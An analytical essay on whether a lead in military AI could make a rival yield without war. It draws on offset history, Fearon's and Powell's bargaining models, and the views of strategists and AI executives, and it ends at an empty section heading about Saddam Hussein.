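# Whether superior military AI could decide a war before it starts

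## What an offset is and what the claim says

In military strategy, an offset is an advantage, usually technological, that a state uses to make up for an opponent's strength in another area, such as troop numbers. Early in the Cold War, the United States relied on nuclear weapons because the Soviet Union and its allies could put far more troops into Europe. In the 1970s, American planners turned to stealth, satellites and precision-guided weapons for the same purpose. In 2014, the Pentagon launched a "third offset" that emphasized robotics and artificial intelligence.

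An ordinary offset helps the side with fewer soldiers hold its own. Some strategists and AI executives now expect much more from military AI. They think an opponent facing clearly better AI would either give in without fighting, because it would be sure to lose, or lose the means to fight within hours. Paul Scharre (2026), a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks AI will not even give the United States another offset, because its chief rival will have much the same technology.

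### The terms

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other side cannot prevent defeat by any means it has, including nuclear weapons. A state that could destroy an enemy's whole army but not its missile submarines would be much stronger, but would not have a decisive advantage. Writers on AI often use a broader term, "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, defines this as a position that brings both economic and military dominance over the rest of the world.

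An AI lead is the margin by which one side's fielded military AI outperforms the other's. A country whose companies own the world's best language model has no AI lead in this sense if its army still picks targets the way it did ten years ago. Parity means that neither side's technology is better by enough to settle the outcome. Scharre's example is the early twentieth century, when all the leading powers had access to tanks, submarines and airplanes, and the hard part was working out how to use them.

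Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to defeat or punish it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of a war against China that the United States might eventually win but will not risk, because it could lose a major city in the process. Coercion means making an opponent give something up or change course, by threat or by limited force. A state that told a rival to shut down its AI program or face attack would be coercing it. Nuclear weapons already deter, but the claim about AI usually requires coercion, because the rival has to hand over something it holds or stop something it is doing.

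### Three meanings of "over before it starts"

In the strongest sense of deciding a war before it starts, the weaker side judges from the forces against it that it would lose, and accepts terms without fighting. In another sense, war does begin, but the opening attack leaves the weaker side unable to resist after the first hours. Amadori and colleagues distinguish these two senses when they write that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop all rival AI programs "either through threat or actual military engagement". People also use the phrase loosely for a short war in which both sides fight and one collapses within days or weeks.

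Short wars do not show that a weaker side will yield or that a first blow can disarm it. The usual example of a one-sided victory is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the ground campaign lasted 100 hours. Iraq did not yield when the coalition assembled, and after more than five weeks of air attack it still had an army in the field for the ground troops to destroy. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents who used roadside bombs.

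The 2026 war with Iran is a similar case with newer technology. Over its 39 days, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes. According to the opening of Scharre's Foreign Affairs article, *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in the same period, and in late June its government was still in place and still had a grip on the Strait of Hormuz. Although the war was short by most standards, Iran, the weaker side, did not give in before it began and was not helpless when it ended.

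### The case for the claim

Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the general view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. For the military side of this view, they repeatedly quote *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people. The targeting software and drones that armies use today play little part in his argument.

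Aschenbrenner expects the military lead to come from research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work day and night, fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from guided munitions, early stealth, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, all of which were good but not miraculous. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

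The arithmetic is roughly consistent. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- or 30-year lead in the Gulf War. At that rate, though, six months would be worth only five years of ordinary progress, and Aschenbrenner also thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". For that to be true, AI would also have to improve so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The first far superhuman systems would then have to do decisive harm before anyone had built new weapons in quantity, for instance by hacking the other side's forces and shutting them down.

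A country that invents a weapon must also equip and train an army to use it. The coalition's soldiers in 1991 had trained on their equipment for years, whereas a lead in superintelligence is at first a lead in ideas. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would also build the factories, which would produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He grants that unknown frictions could slow this down.

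All three senses of "over before it starts" appear in the chapter. The Gulf War comparison is about a short war. The disarming version is the argument that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents," because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from behind the lines, and missile defenses would stop what was left. The third sense is a settlement that Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and other adversaries once it is clear that it will win. They would accept limits on superintelligence in exchange for noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, because they would know that they could not win.

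The period before that point looks less peaceful. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expects "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy's AI lead becomes irreversible. A state that did this would be starting a war because of that lead.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more diplomatic version of the case in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they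 too were better off giving up the competition than fighting "a superior foe". Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War had ended and democracies had the upper hand.

Amodei's plan relies only on the rival yielding and includes no disarming strike. It also requires less of the technology than Aschenbrenner's account does, because the rival gets something for giving in and the military lead only has to make refusal the worse choice. Amodei calls the plan a "current guess" and thinks it would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance rewards and threats.

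A third line of argument is older and concerns battle more than superintelligence. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, set it out in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". In a later book extract, Husain and Allen define hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the "observe-orient-decide-act" loop, the cycle in which a fighter notices something, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out. Software does this faster than people and does not tire, and an army can copy it cheaply onto thousands of machines.

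The military advantage comes from concentration. An attacker needs to be stronger than the enemy only at one place, and only until enemy reinforcements can arrive. If machines can gather sensors and weapons there almost instantly, strike, and scatter again, a small force can win at that place and then repeat the attack elsewhere. Husain and Allen argue that doing this often enough neutralizes much larger forces and often leaves them "dislocated psychologically". This is a classic offset, in which speed and coordination make up for smaller numbers. It depends on the enemy being slower. It also describes how to win a war already under way, so a further argument is needed to show that an opponent would not fight at all.

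The closest Chinese statement of the claim comes from a military expert surnamed Li, quoted in The Washington Times (2019). Li argued that a force with "algorithm superiority" will predict the course of a battle quickly and accurately, choose the best way to fight it, and so achieve "prevailing before battle starts". The expert is very probably Li Minghai of China's National Defense University, who introduced the idea of an "algorithm game" in two articles early that year, according to Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*. It is not obvious which sense Li had in mind, because a commander who can foresee how a battle will go may still have to fight it.

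Chinese views vary too. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organization CNA, covers some writers who expect AI to favor whoever moves first and to make first strikes easier, which fits the disarming sense. Some also expect cheap robotic forces to make war more likely, because fewer people would die and fighting would cost less.

### The case against it

Scharre argues that an offset strategy based on AI "will not work." Past offset strategies worked because the United States had major leads in stealth and precision weapons. In AI, Scharre puts the United States and China at "essentially technological parity," with Chinese models only months behind American ones, and sees no prospect of the United States regaining a discernible advantage. Companies develop the technology for the commercial market, and it spreads faster than armed forces can absorb it.

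On this account, the advantage goes to whoever adopts a technology well. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it gave the Royal Air Force control of naval aviation. Scharre allows that the United States could still have some edge. Chip controls and a crackdown on the copying of models might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, and the side with more computing power could run AI on a larger scale even if both sides' models were equally good.

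Although they reach different conclusions, Scharre and Aschenbrenner both think China can stay close to the United States in AI. Aschenbrenner describes how it might do so, by building more power plants and stealing American algorithms. The two disagree about how much a lead of a few months would matter. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from human-level to superhuman in that time, while Scharre thinks an army needs longer than that to put a new model to use.

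Scharre also takes hyperwar seriously, as something that might arrive over several decades. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes swarms of thousands of drones on both sides, reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, and worries about how anyone would end such a war. If both sides fight at machine speed, neither has the advantage that Husain and Allen describe. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, goes further and argues that when technologically equal states fight for survival, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

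There is similar skepticism in China. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of how AI changes war, Jia and Wang (2020) conclude that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence, leaves intact the stability that rests on nuclear weapons, and helps preserve a fragile balance between those powers.

One can expect lopsided victories even if the technology spreads. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, attributes the advantage to faster learning and says that a force that can revise its tactics overnight "will crush" one that takes years to buy equipment. Such a lead would be hard for a rival to copy, but it would also be hard to see in advance, so the rival may not give in before a war.

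### What an assessor has to find out

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions that superintelligence must meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The gain has to come as a very rapid leap, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. And it has to undermine nuclear deterrence. If the weaker side is to give in without fighting, it must also be able to see that it would lose, and must prefer the terms on offer to fighting anyway. Someone judging the claim therefore needs answers to these questions, in this order:

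1. When does knowing who would win make a war unnecessary, and why do states sometimes fight even so?
2. What did the earlier American offsets achieve, and how long did each advantage last?
3. How large is anyone's AI lead, in fielded forces as well as in laboratory models?
4. How much is better AI worth in combat, for example between aircraft, and can numbers make up for it?
5. When both sides have the technology, does it bring a quick decision or a long war?
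6. Could a first blow destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate?
7. Do much weaker states in fact give in when a stronger one threatens them?

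## Work out when a known winner makes war unnecessary

War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen anyway, even when leaders on both sides sensibly weigh what they could gain and lose. His answer matters for the claim about AI because a state's strength and its opponent's knowledge of that strength have different effects.

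### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose countries A and B both want something worth 100, such as a piece of territory. They can divide it in any proportion or fight. The winner of a war takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. If A has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A, so A will accept any deal that gives it 50 or more. War is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will concede up to 70. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both sides, and these deals make up the bargaining range. In general, if A has a p% chance of winning, A's share in these deals runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs, although neither side can get less than 0 or more than 100.

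Now suppose A has much better military AI and a 95% chance of winning. A will accept nothing below 85. War is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to B, so B would rather concede all 100 than fight.

The lead has reduced what B can keep in a deal from between 30 and 50 to at most 15. But a deal existed in both cases, and one would also exist if the two sides were equal. As long as both sides agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep a deal, they have no need to fight, whatever those odds are.

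At 95%, B gives up everything only because a war would cost it more than its 5% chance of winning is worth. If war cost B the equivalent of 2, B would insist on keeping at least 3. Fearon measures costs against the value of what is at stake, so a country that cares enormously about its independence has low costs in this sense even if it expects terrible damage. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries generally give way when the difference in power is huge, but that small ones sometimes fight hard for their independence.

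A may also misjudge how much B is willing to suffer. Suppose both sides agree that A would win 60% of the time, but A cannot tell whether war would cost B 10 or 50 and thinks the two equally likely. If A asks for 70, B will accept in either case. If A asks for all 100, B will accept if its costs are high and fight if they are low. Asking for 100 therefore gives A an even chance of getting 100 and an even chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 75, which is better than a certain 70. The two sides then fight half the time even though they agree about who is stronger.

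### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Suppose A believes it has a 95% chance of winning, while B believes A's chance is 60%. A wants at least 85, and B will offer at most 70, so no deal satisfies both and they fight.

In general, A demands its own estimate of its chances minus its costs, and B offers its own estimate of A's chances plus its costs. The demand exceeds the offer when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the two sides' combined costs. In this example, the estimates differ by 35 points and the combined costs are 20. If B's estimate rose to 76%, B would offer up to 86, enough to meet A's demand for 85.

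A gap this large makes war possible but not certain, because leaders can change their minds when they see how the other side bargains. In *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

When each side loses less from fighting, smaller disagreements about who would win can lead to war. If robots did most of the fighting and each side lost only 5 instead of 10, the largest gap between their estimates that still allows a deal would fall from 20 points to 10. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 95% and B puts A's chance at 84%, a gap of 11 points. With losses of 10, A would want at least 85 and B would offer up to 94, so they could settle. With losses of 5, A would want at least 90 and B would offer at most 89, leaving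 no deal that both would accept. A weak country would also have less reason to surrender. With losses of 5, B would be indifferent between giving up everything and fighting with a 5% chance of winning.

In interviews with OpenAI staff for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), senior national security experts raised a similar worry, that AI could make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. Scharre doubts that robots will save many lives. The inventor of the Gatling gun hoped that automatic fire would reduce the number of soldiers on the battlefield, but later machine guns helped cause the huge casualties of the First World War.

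Even if war stays expensive, a bigger prize shrinks the tolerable gap just as a lower cost does. If fighting still costs each side 10 but the prize is worth 1,000, the tolerable gap is only 2 points. Lasting military dominance through superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner describes it, would be such a prize.

### Why software is hard to compare

Leaders who had the same information and reasoned perfectly would agree on each side's odds of winning, so Fearon attributes disagreement between rational leaders to the secrets each side keeps about its own forces. War is so complicated that real leaders may also draw different conclusions from the same facts, and Fearon suspects this could be the more important cause. If secrets were the main problem, a government whose opponent refused to back down should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than it had thought, but Fearon knew of no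 clear case of this.

AI makes both problems worse. Scharre notes that a country can count an opponent's ships, planes and tanks, but would find it very hard to learn whose swarming software is better without fighting. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. They also describe how a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computers. Both sides might then expect to win.

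Pruet and colleagues also note that current models can solve many problems only with enough computing power to reason for longer. Even a rival that had stolen a copy of a model would therefore have to guess how much computing power its owner could devote to it in a war. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general they interviewed, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

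Scharre also expects some governments to overestimate their own systems, as some early users of Tesla's Autopilot trusted it too much and died in crashes. Overconfidence on the stronger side would widen the gap between the two sides' estimates. In the example, A's 95% could be the mistaken estimate and B's 60% the correct one.

On the other hand, AI could help governments see what their rivals are doing, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps sees the main danger as a long period in which nobody knows what rivals' AI can do. Faster and more open development could shorten that period, and advanced AI might then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

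Scharre's example of the benefits of transparency is the period before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when American intelligence saw the attack coming and Washington shared the evidence with its allies. But analysts could not tell from watching the troops how well they would fight. Many, including Scharre, expected Russia to win within about 30 days. They had underestimated Ukraine's advantages in morale, leadership and unit cohesion, which do not show up in satellite images. Morale would matter less in a war between robots, but software quality would matter more, and it does not show up in satellite images either.

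### Showing a capability or hiding it

A can do little to close the gap by telling B how strong it is, because a weaker country would make the same boast. Fearon argues that a signal is convincing only if it requires enough sacrifice that a weaker or less determined country might not send it, as when a government mobilizes its army. For military AI, a large exercise in which drones kept working together under heavy jamming would be more convincing than an announcement.

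Such an exercise would also help B prepare. Fearon's historical example of this problem is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own little-tested army had improved. It offered compromises, which Russia refused because it did not think Japan would dare to attack. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said that its army was good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

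In the bargaining example, whether A gains by revealing a secret capability depends on how far B's countermeasures would then reduce A's chance of winning. Suppose the capability gives A a 95% chance, but B doesn't know about it and still thinks A's chance is 60%. If A keeps the secret and fights, it can expect 85. If A reveals the capability and countermeasures reduce its chance to 70%, B will concede at most 80, so A prefers to keep the secret and fight. If countermeasures reduce A's chance only to 90%, B will concede everything, and A can do better by revealing the capability. The break-even point is 75%, a loss of 20 percentage points, which is again the sum of the two sides' costs.

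It therefore matters what kind of lead A has. A can reveal an advantage in factories or computing power without losing it, because B cannot quickly build its own. But an advantage that depends on a flaw in B's software may disappear as soon as B learns about the flaw and fixes it. One of the quickest ways superintelligence might decide a war is by hacking an enemy's forces and shutting them down, and that advantage could be lost in the same way. A country that could do this would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and its opponent would then have no reason to give in.

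A does not have to reveal everything, though, only enough to bring the gap below 20 points, and it may be able to show what a system does without showing how. B's spies may also narrow the gap. A could also test its systems against a realistic opponent and find that its own chances are closer to 79% than 95%, which would narrow the gap enough too. Fearon mentions a more violent method, in which a rising state seeks out a war to prove that it is stronger than others realize, so the first convincing demonstration of superior military AI might be a war against a country other than B.

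### A lead that is still coming

Even perfect information may not prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that explanations based on missing information give an odd account of 1939. If ignorance had been the main problem, Britain should have become more willing to settle with Hitler as it learned what he wanted, but it became less willing. Powell's main alternative is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them will have a reason to break it later.

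An expected AI lead can create this problem. Suppose B would have a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance once A's new AI is in service. Here the prize is worth 100 in every period, which might be a year. A war does lasting damage that lowers each side's payoff by 10 in every period. A's lead begins in the next period and lasts for n periods.

If B attacks now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 in each period, or 40(1 + n) in total. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 in the current period. From then on, A could get 90 − 10 = 80 per period by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and B can get at most 20. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 20n to B. B gains by attacking now if 40(1 + n) is greater than 100 + 20n, which is true if the lead would last more than three periods (n > 3).

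| Periods the lead lasts | Value to B of attacking now | Most B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 160 | 160 |
| 4 | 200 | 180 |
| 10 | 440 | 300 |

These figures assume that A is as generous as it can credibly be. If A drove the hardest possible bargain after its lead arrived, B would get nothing in the later periods, because war would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to B. B would then gain by attacking if the lead lasted just two periods.

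Both sides would be better off if A could credibly promise B 45 in every period. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects A to invade later.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both offer benefits to countries that give in, but the rival would have to trust the leading side to go on sharing the benefits of AI after it no longer had to. Fearon suggests that the rising state give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. European states that gained territory once did something similar by letting others make compensating gains. The equivalent in AI might be to share chips or models before one side gains the lead, but Amodei's plan keeps chips away from adversaries. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself help countries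 make binding commitments, which would remove the problem if it worked.

Giving up an AI program also makes a country weaker in the next dispute, unlike giving up an ordinary piece of territory. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. A main reason was that the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland fought a much stronger opponent.

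Powell shows that the danger of such an attack comes from large, rapid shifts in power. In the example, B's chances fall by 40 points, while the two sides' costs add up to only 20. If war cost each side 20 or more per period, B would never gain by attacking, however long the lead lasted. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than that. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

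An attack that a country makes because it expects to be weaker later is called preventive. History suggests that this motive is real but rarely enough by itself to cause a war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Fearon thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk war but was not the whole cause of it. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI will be able to do, so an expected AI lead could provoke an attack even if the lead would never have arrived.

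An endless race can also make war look attractive when neither side expects to pull ahead. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, though the United States never launched such a war. In the example, two equal countries that split the prize get 50 per period, while war is worth 40. If keeping up with the other side costs more than 10 per period, a war that ended the race would look better.

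### An advantage to striking first

A new weapon can also give an advantage to whichever side attacks first. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% of the time if B did. A will attack unless a deal gives it at least 65. B will attack unless the deal gives A 55 or less. No division satisfies both, even though both know the odds exactly, because the 30-point advantage of attacking first is larger than the combined costs of 20.

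Fearon doubts that real advantages are often this large. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first gave a large advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage would still narrow the bargaining range and make other disagreements harder to settle. Fearon also notes that weapons can make battles more decisive without favoring the attacker. Such weapons make war a bigger gamble for everyone, which may make leaders more cautious.

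AI that could disarm an enemy in the first hours of a war would favor the attacker. It would also give the enemy a reason to use its weapons in a crisis before losing them.

### The conditions for yielding without a fight

B will give in only if A's margin is real and B has no adequate counter to it, even after learning how it works. B must also see the margin clearly enough that the two sides' estimates of the war's outcome differ by less than what they would lose in total by fighting. And neither side can have much to gain from attacking early, either to gain the advantage of striking first or to act before the other side takes an expected lead.

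Some of these conditions conflict. If B sees a large lead coming several years ahead, it has time to attack. If A hides the lead until it is complete, B may not believe in it. A very fast leap in AI, of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, would leave B little time to attack, but also little time to understand how far behind it had fallen. A slow and visible rise would be safer, because the two sides could adjust their terms as the odds changed, but it would also give B years to catch up.

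## Compare the three earlier American offsets

Pentagon officials numbered the three offsets when they wanted support for the third. Nobody in the 1950s called nuclear weapons an offset, though Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, later talked of offsetting Soviet numbers with technology. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the first two were meant to stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe, which never came. Nobody could prove that the offsets had prevented it, so the third started from an unproven record of success. Historians can still establish roughly how large a lead each offset gave the United States, how long it lasted, how rivals responded and which wars broke out anyway.

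### The nuclear lead

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but its own planners doubted that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The American lead was not a decisive advantage, because the Soviet army would still have been able to advance across Western Europe.

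The American atomic monopoly did not keep Stalin from starting a confrontation either. In June 1948 he cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. The United States moved B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain. The Western allies supplied the sectors by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Officials in Washington concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked. The bomb may explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, but the airlift might have beaten the blockade without it.

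The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American forecasters had expected. The warhead numbers below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
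| 1957 | 6,444 | 660 | 10 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 8 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 |

Official American figures differ somewhat and put the peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

The American position worsened between 1953 and 1960 even though the ratio hardly changed, because the number of Soviet bombs that could reach American cities was rising from almost nothing. In June 1950, the Soviet Union could strike the United States only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbors on merchant ships. By 1954 it had aircraft that could deliver bombs to America, and in 1957 it tested the first intercontinental missile, according to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article on Soviet policy.

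Some Americans called the lead a "wasting asset" and wanted to use it before it disappeared. They reasoned like the declining state in Powell's account of preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

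*NSC-68*, a policy paper that a State Department team under Paul Nitze wrote between February and April 1950, rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union and called for a large military build-up instead. The team had moral objections to an attack and did not expect bombing alone to make Moscow surrender. Eisenhower's administration reconsidered the question and ruled out preventive war in 1954. Another reason against attacking was that American planners expected to lose much of Western Europe, at least for a time, even if the United States eventually won the war.

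In June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. That month, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. In the autumn, China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent hundreds of thousands of troops to fight the Americans. The war ended in 1953 close to where it had begun. American nuclear superiority did not prevent the invasion or the Chinese intervention, though it may help explain why Soviet pilots fought only in secret.

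Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, used nuclear weapons as an offset in the strict sense. According to Gentile and colleagues, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies, and Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy. Under his New Look policy, the United States kept a smaller army in Europe and threatened to answer an invasion with "massive retaliatory damage". The US Army redesigned its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, but the new structure depended on equipment that did not exist yet and gave each commander too many units to control. The Army had dropped it by the early 1960s.

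*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) dates the strategy of massive retaliation to the years from 1954 to 1960. The threat became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could hit back, because a president who carried it out over a minor attack would risk American cities. President Kennedy replaced massive retaliation with Flexible Response, which gave the United States more ways to fight without nuclear weapons. Gentile and colleagues note that these options also let the United States enter the Vietnam War in small steps. North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, outlasted the United States.

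People often date Soviet nuclear parity to about 1970. By then the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, and either country could have destroyed the other after absorbing a first attack. The Soviet Union was still well behind in total warheads and did not catch up until the late 1970s. The American monopoly had lasted four years, and clear American superiority perhaps fifteen more. The Soviet Union had responded by building the same weapon at enormous expense. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that the world had produced some 125,000 warheads by 2013 and that the two rivals had made about 97% of them.

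The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other when the ratio was 235 to 1, when it was 10 to 1, or after parity. If American superiority had been the main restraint on the Soviet army, an attack should have become more likely as that superiority shrank. Nuclear weapons may well have kept the peace, but fear of retaliation explains the whole period better than the size of the American lead does. Khrushchev's government expressed that fear in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when it lectured the Chinese that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle".

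### Precision weapons and the Soviet reaction

By the mid-1970s, the United States could no longer rely on a nuclear lead, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO in Europe by about three to one. American defense budgets had fallen after Vietnam. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, losses in armored units had reached 50%, which showed how destructive a modern tank war would be. Harold Brown and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, looked for equipment that would make each American soldier more effective.

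The Soviet Union planned to attack in waves, with a second echelon of tanks driving through any gap the first had opened. The United States aimed to destroy the second echelon before it arrived. Airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front, computers and radio links would pass on their position, and aircraft and missiles would hit them with guided weapons. Stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar, would get through Soviet air defenses. In 1978, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, began testing radar, missiles and guided submunitions together in a program called Assault Breaker.

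Perry told Congress the same year that these weapons would move the competition to an area where the United States had "a fundamental long-term advantage". Andrew Marshall, another of the strategy's architects, thought the weapons would also help by hurting the Soviet economy if Moscow tried to keep up. Gentile and colleagues stress that the Army also changed how it planned to fight. Its 1982 doctrine, AirLand Battle, combined ground attacks with air strikes deep behind the front and relied on technology that already worked.

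The most important evidence about the size of this lead comes from the Soviet side. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in 1984 that new guided weapons and sensors were making conventional arms many times more destructive, so that they approached nuclear weapons in their effects. He wanted the Soviet Union to build such systems too. The journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled that Ogarkov had complained to him in the early 1980s that American children played with computers while parts of the Soviet defense ministry had none. The Soviet leadership removed Ogarkov from his post in September 1984.

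A rival's senior officer recognized the American lead years before anyone tested it in a large war. Washington had helped by revealing what it could do while keeping the methods secret. Brown announced in August 1980 that American engineers had made stealth work, but the Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 stealth attack plane until 1988.

The effect of this recognition is harder to establish. The Soviet Union did not surrender anything in the early 1980s because of guided weapons. Its retreat from Eastern Europe at the end of the decade had economic and political causes that would have existed without those weapons. Nobody can say whether the weapons deterred an invasion without knowing whether Soviet leaders would otherwise have ordered one.

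### Iraq in 1991

Iraq was the first large opponent to face these weapons, after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. American superiority may have contributed to the invasion. According to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), Saddam Hussein expected the Soviet decline to leave the United States unchallenged for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored the balance of power. He feared that the United States and Israel would use those years to overthrow him, and he took Kuwait's overproduction of oil as a sign that the plot had begun.

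The Gulf War's air campaign started on January 17, 1991, the ground attack started on February 24, and the fighting stopped on February 28. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 dead among 795,000 Coalition troops. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France in 1939–40. Aschenbrenner's figure of 292 deaths probably includes accidents.

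Hardly anyone had expected this. Every published forecast was too high, the best by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. The forecasters included many of the leading American experts, who knew far more about American weapons than any Iraqi did. If they had not seen how large the American advantage was, Saddam could hardly have yielded because of it.

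### Why Saddam did not withdraw

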